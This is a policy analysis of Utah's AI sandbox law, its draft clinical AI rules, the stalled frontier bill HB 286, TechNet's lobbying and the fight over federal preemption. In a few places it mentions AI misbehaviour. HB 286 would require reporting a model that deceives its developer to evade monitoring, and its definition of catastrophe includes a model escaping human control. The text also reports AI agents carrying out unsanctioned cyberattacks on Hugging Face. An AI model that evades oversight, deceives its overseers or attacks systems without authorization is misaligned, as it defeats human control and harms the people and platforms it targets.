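Officials told the medical board that the state had no motive beyond "determining the best public policy for Utahns", according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*. They can also cite the required signature of a second agency, the Division of Professional Licensing, but it belongs to the same department as the Office, so its approval is not an independent check. Outside evaluators could provide an independent check, although the Office decides which ones to approve.

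### Has the sandbox taught Utah how to legislate?

Two pieces of lawmaking allow a rough test of Utah's approach, which Banta calls "learn-as-it-goes".

The first is HB 452, the 2025 law on mental health chatbots. It limits what a chatbot may do with personal information and requires it to disclose that it is AI. The Office lists the law among those it supported and says the law gave companies a clear path to offering these products. But the Office could not have learned much from test results, because ElizaChat signed its agreement around December 2024 and the legislature passed HB 452 in the session that began the following month. The Office could still have learned from negotiating that agreement and from talking to companies, though a state can consult companies without relaxing any rules for them.

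The stronger case is a draft called "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance", which the Office posted on 24 November 2026 after working on it with Representative Dave Shallenberger. It is meant for the 2027 session and, in the Office's words, is "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes its three classes of clinical AI:

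- *Assistive* systems draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, and a licensed provider makes the decision.
- *Directive* systems act before a provider reviews the case, under an approved written protocol.
- *Integrated autonomous* systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

Under the draft, meaningful review means that a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, and can change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterward, or giving a clinician too many cases to judge properly does not count. The later stages of the Legion and Nolla pilots rely on these kinds of checks, so the draft would class their products as directive or autonomous at that point. Such systems could operate only under a mitigation agreement, which could not waive malpractice liability.

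The draft would also expose whoever controls a directive or autonomous system, including its developer, to malpractice claims as a health care provider. An injured patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. This is hard to reconcile with TechNet's request that states not hold developers liable for unforeseen results.

Much of this plausibly comes from the pilots. The ban on waiving malpractice liability would put an existing practice into law, and the definition of review addresses the central question in the Doctronic dispute. But the main lesson may have come from the dispute rather than the data. State of Utah slides on the medical board's AI work group listed two gaps in regulation, the lack of a line between autonomous and assistive AI and the lack of standard reporting for near misses. The state could have heard about both from the board before signing anything.

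The state has so far learned little about autonomous care from the pilots, because Doctronic's doctors were still authorizing every renewal three weeks before the draft appeared. The draft therefore keeps autonomous systems in the sandbox instead of setting permanent standards for them. Under current law, even a successful product would have to stop operating autonomously after three years unless the legislature changed the rules. The sandbox will close on 1 July 2027 unless legislators extend it again.

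## Can the Utah model replace frontier safety rules?

The Act cannot replace a frontier safety bill because it places no safety duties on the companies that build the most capable models. A more defensible claim, closer to TechNet's position, is that states should keep to laws like Utah's and leave frontier models to the federal government. That approach works only if the federal government regulates those models, and Congress has not done so.

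### Who has held Utah up as a model

In October 2025 TechNet gave New Mexico legislators a presentation titled *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*. Utah was the only example under the heading "Sandboxes". The single slide on SB 149 describes the Learning Laboratory and its mitigation agreements, without giving results or praise. The slide is in a part titled "Balanced Policies Supporting Responsible Innovation", but that part also includes a slide criticizing Colorado's AI law as an "untested framework", so inclusion alone was not an endorsement. The presentation does not mention frontier safety bills.

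TechNet does not support every AI bill that includes a sandbox. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, HB 149, creates a sandbox and bans AI intended to encourage self-harm, discriminate unlawfully or produce child sexual abuse material. TechNet told the New Mexico legislators that it was "ultimately neutral" on the Texas bill and still wanted parts of it clarified.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, was much more positive about Utah. ALEC (2024) praised the state for pioneering "a better path forward" and credited SB 149 with inspiring its own model law. ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* uses Utah's names for the Office, the Learning Laboratory and the mitigation agreement, and includes the clause on restitution to users that Utah repealed in 2026. ALEC liked that SB 149 makes the people using AI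 responsible for compliance, not the developer of a general-purpose model. It contrasted Utah with states that regulate "algorithmic bias", the concern behind Colorado's law, but did not mention frontier safety.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, did make that comparison in *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy*, which called ALEC's model a "welcome alternative" to heavy-handed measures in Colorado and California. The California measure was SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions before training them. R Street objected to regulating AI "at the model level", but did not explain how a Learning Laboratory would reduce the risks SB 1047 was meant to address.

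Utah also promotes its own approach. In an opinion piece published by the Utah Department of Commerce, Governor Spencer Cox wrote, "We don't have to choose between innovation and safety," and said he hoped federal agencies and other states would "consider the Utah model".

### TechNet on frontier rules

TechNet signed two coalition letters against SB 1047, both led by the California Chamber of Commerce. Neither mentions Utah. The first is dated thirteen days after Utah's governor signed SB 149, and TechNet's signatory was Dylan Hoffman, who covered both California and Utah.

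In that letter, CalChamber (2024) and its allies argued that the federal government was already dealing with frontier safety. They also argued that developers could not comply with SB 1047, because it would have required them to judge a model safe before training it, and they need a trained model to test. The second letter, CalChamber's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), dismissed "threats that in no way appear to be imminent". But the coalition also offered to support a later California bill, perhaps one based on federal safety standards. The governor vetoed SB 1047.

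California enacted a narrower frontier law, SB 53, in 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists TechNet's position as "oppose-unless-amended", but cautions that some groups' positions might not reflect late amendments. No TechNet letter explaining this position has surfaced. No letter has surfaced on New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, either, which the governor signed in December 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. There is therefore no evidence that TechNet used Utah as an argument against any of these three bills.

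TechNet set out its wider position in *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a comment sent to the White House science office on 27 October. It argued that existing law can manage most AI risks and that new rules should fill only proven gaps. It backed the SANDBOX Act, Senator Ted Cruz's bill for a federal sandbox program led by the science office. TechNet wanted agencies to grant temporary waivers, collect data on the results and use that data to update permanent rules.

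In the same comment, TechNet asked for a moratorium on state laws about "the development of frontier AI models" until federal rules and national standards exist. Under its proposal, states could still act on high-risk consumer uses of AI that no existing rule covers.

In its 2026 federal principles, TechNet again calls for federal sandboxes, especially in finance and health care, and for preemption, which means federal law would override state law. TechNet also considers mandatory independent audits of AI systems "premature". In the AI chapter of its 2026 state principles, it asks instead for a safe harbor for companies that publish and follow "clear testing and mitigation policies". Those policies would resemble the safety plans that frontier bills require, but companies would choose whether to publish them and would get legal protection in return.

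### HB 286, Utah's own frontier bill

In 2026 Utah considered adding frontier rules to its existing laws. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), or HB 286, would have required large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The bill applied mainly to developers that had used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had annual revenue of at least $500 million. It defined a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model also had to contribute to the incident in one of three ways: by helping someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control.

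Developers would also have had to publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a model. They would have had to report safety incidents to the Office, which also runs the sandbox, and send it quarterly summaries of the risks from models used inside the company.

Much of this came from California's SB 53:

| | Utah's HB 286 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of developer covered by the main duties | At least 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
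| Subject of the published plan | Catastrophic risks, plus child safety for widely used chatbots | Catastrophic risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior | Reportable even if nobody is hurt | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
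| Whistleblower protection | Any employee | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million |

TechNet's Andrew Wood testified against the bill before a House committee on 27 January. Utah News Dispatch reported that he said it took an "overly prescriptive and untested approach" and went well beyond the laws in California and New York, with extra requirements and faster timelines. He also objected to combining child safety with highly technical rules for frontier models. He did not offer the sandbox as an alternative in the remarks reported.

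HB 286 went further than California's law, as Wood said. But its reporting deadlines were the same as California's, at least in the version its sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, proposed the day after the hearing. Wood may have been objecting to something in the earlier text.

His point about child safety is stronger. A company would have had to report any case in which its chatbot treated a minor in a way that, from a human, would count as recklessly causing "severe emotional distress". A company with millions of users would struggle to apply that test consistently. Still, this is a reason to split the bill and keep the frontier half.

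HB 286 also met several of TechNet's usual requests. Only the attorney general could seek penalties, developers could redact trade secrets, and Fiefia had already removed a mandatory outside audit. According to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, most AI companies had voluntarily promised to write safety plans. For them, the bill's main effect would have been to let Utah penalize a company for breaking that promise.

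The committee unanimously approved HB 286, as it had SB 149 two years earlier. On 12 February, the White House wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the sponsor of SB 149 and by then the Senate majority leader. The White House was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable", according to Axios' *Scoop*. The letter gave no legal reason. A source told Axios that White House officials had spoken to Fiefia several times without proposing any change that would make the bill acceptable.

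Days later, the House majority leader moved to set the bill aside, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*. The House speaker said that legislators would keep studying the bill and that he understood the administration's concerns. The House sent it back to the Rules Committee on 3 March, according to the advocacy group Better Utah, and BillTrack50 lists it as not passed on 6 March. HB 286 never received a final House vote or reached the Senate, although Broadband Breakfast reported that it died in the Senate.

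TechNet opposed the bill before the White House letter, but the committee approved it anyway. Nothing links TechNet to the letter, and White House pressure is the more likely reason the bill stalled.

### Does the case for the Utah model hold up?

The case for using Utah's approach in place of state frontier rules combines arguments from TechNet and its allies. It has four premises:

1. Existing law already covers most harms from AI.
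2. New rules should follow evidence.
3. Sandboxes supply that evidence.
4. State frontier rules fragment the national market.

Existing law covers many harms from AI, and Utah's lawsuit against Snap may show that it covers more than companies expect, but it is less suited to catastrophic risks. Consumer law mostly penalizes violations after they happen, which is little help after a disaster that kills dozens of people. Some warning signs also don't involve consumers. Unlike SB 149, HB 286 would have required a developer to report a model that deceived the company to get around its monitoring, if this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

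TechNet's coalition argued in the first SB 1047 letter that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm". That leaves out harm that no user intended. In 2026 AI agents carried out unsanctioned cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. After such an incident, a reporting duty would help establish what the developer knew and which safeguards failed.

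It is reasonable to want evidence before regulating frontier models, but this supports HB 286 at least as well as the sandbox, because legislators need some way to get that evidence from the companies that have it. The bill would have made developers explain their own tests and safety thresholds, without prescribing particular ones, and the Office would have used their incident reports to recommend changes to the law every year.

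Utah's sandbox cannot meet that need. A company training a frontier model has no reason to apply for relief, since Utah has no rule against training one. Joint interpretation agreements have the same limit, because they concern only existing state rules. The Office could choose frontier risks as a research topic, but it would depend on what developers chose to reveal.

Fragmentation is a reasonable worry about state AI laws in general. TechNet counted more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025 and complained of conflicting definitions of terms such as "high-risk AI". But frontier laws have been converging. New York's governor proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act with wording that almost exactly matched SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). A developer could have reused most of its California plan in Utah, but it would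 still have had to report to another agency, and HB 286's child safety rules show that a state can add to a law it copies.

### Could federal rules fill the gap?

Defenders of the Utah model can accept that a sandbox does nothing about catastrophic risk and argue that this is a federal responsibility. States would oversee how people use AI, and the federal government would oversee the most capable models, because those could endanger people in every state. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) gives this argument some support. It put enforcement and reporting at $208,000 a year, after $54,800 in start-up costs. That might pay for one or two specialists to collect safety plans, but not for the state to test frontier models itself. California's law already requires developers to publish their plans, which people in Utah can read.

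Cullimore accepts part of this reasoning. He told Deseret News (2025) that it would be appropriate to place federal conditions on "foundational regulation", meaning state rules that restrict the technology AI companies can develop. Cox likewise stressed that Utah's laws do not tell companies how to develop their models.

The problem with TechNet's moratorium is that states would have to stop work on frontier laws before federal rules existed, then wait however long Congress took to pass them. If Congress never acted, neither the states nor the federal government would set the rules.

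Governor Cox promotes the Utah model, but he evidently thinks frontier rules are still needed. On 14 September 2026 he asked Congress to require reports of safety incidents, protect employees who raise concerns and provide for independent evaluations of the most advanced models, KSL reported. HB 286 contained the first two measures. On evaluations he went further than the bill, which would only have made developers describe how they used outside evaluators. He agrees with TechNet that the framework should be national.

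Congress may not agree. On the same day, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The Senate majority leader was open to "light touch" regulation. Gehrke (2026) reported in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* that other Republican governors had joined Democratic ones in asking for federal guardrails.

### Praising a state law while seeking preemption

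TechNet can use Utah as an example and ask for preemption without contradicting itself, but only if the preemption is limited to the development of frontier models. Its proposed moratorium would have blocked the frontier half of HB 286 but not SB 149.

In 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. A Senate version instead offered $500 million in AI infrastructure grants to states that paused enforcement of their AI laws. Cox and Cullimore feared that the restrictions would cover Utah's laws. Cullimore told Deseret News that the drafting was "so broad that it potentially encompassed all of that stuff". Utah House leaders and 62 Utah legislators sent Congress a letter of protest written by Fiefia. Cox said that AI companies supported Utah's approach, but the newspaper does not name any.

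The dispute resumed in late November 2025, when twelve Republican legislators from Utah urged Congress to reject a preemption provision in the annual defense bill (KPCW, 2025). In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. After the White House moved against HB 286, Cox publicly objected to the administration's interference in state policy (KUER, *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026). In March, a group of state lawmakers asked the White House to stop blocking state AI laws, "including those advanced by Republican legislatures" (*State Lawmaker Letter Let States Legislate on AI*, 2026).

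In its 2026 federal principles, TechNet goes beyond its earlier moratorium and calls for federal law to displace "additional or inconsistent" state regulation wherever federal law already addresses the same harm. On a broad reading, that could include Utah's disclosure rule, because federal consumer law already bans deceptive business practices. The sandbox is probably safer from preemption, since its best-known agreements relax ordinary licensing rules that would exist without AI. There is no known TechNet statement on whether preemption should spare the Utah Act.
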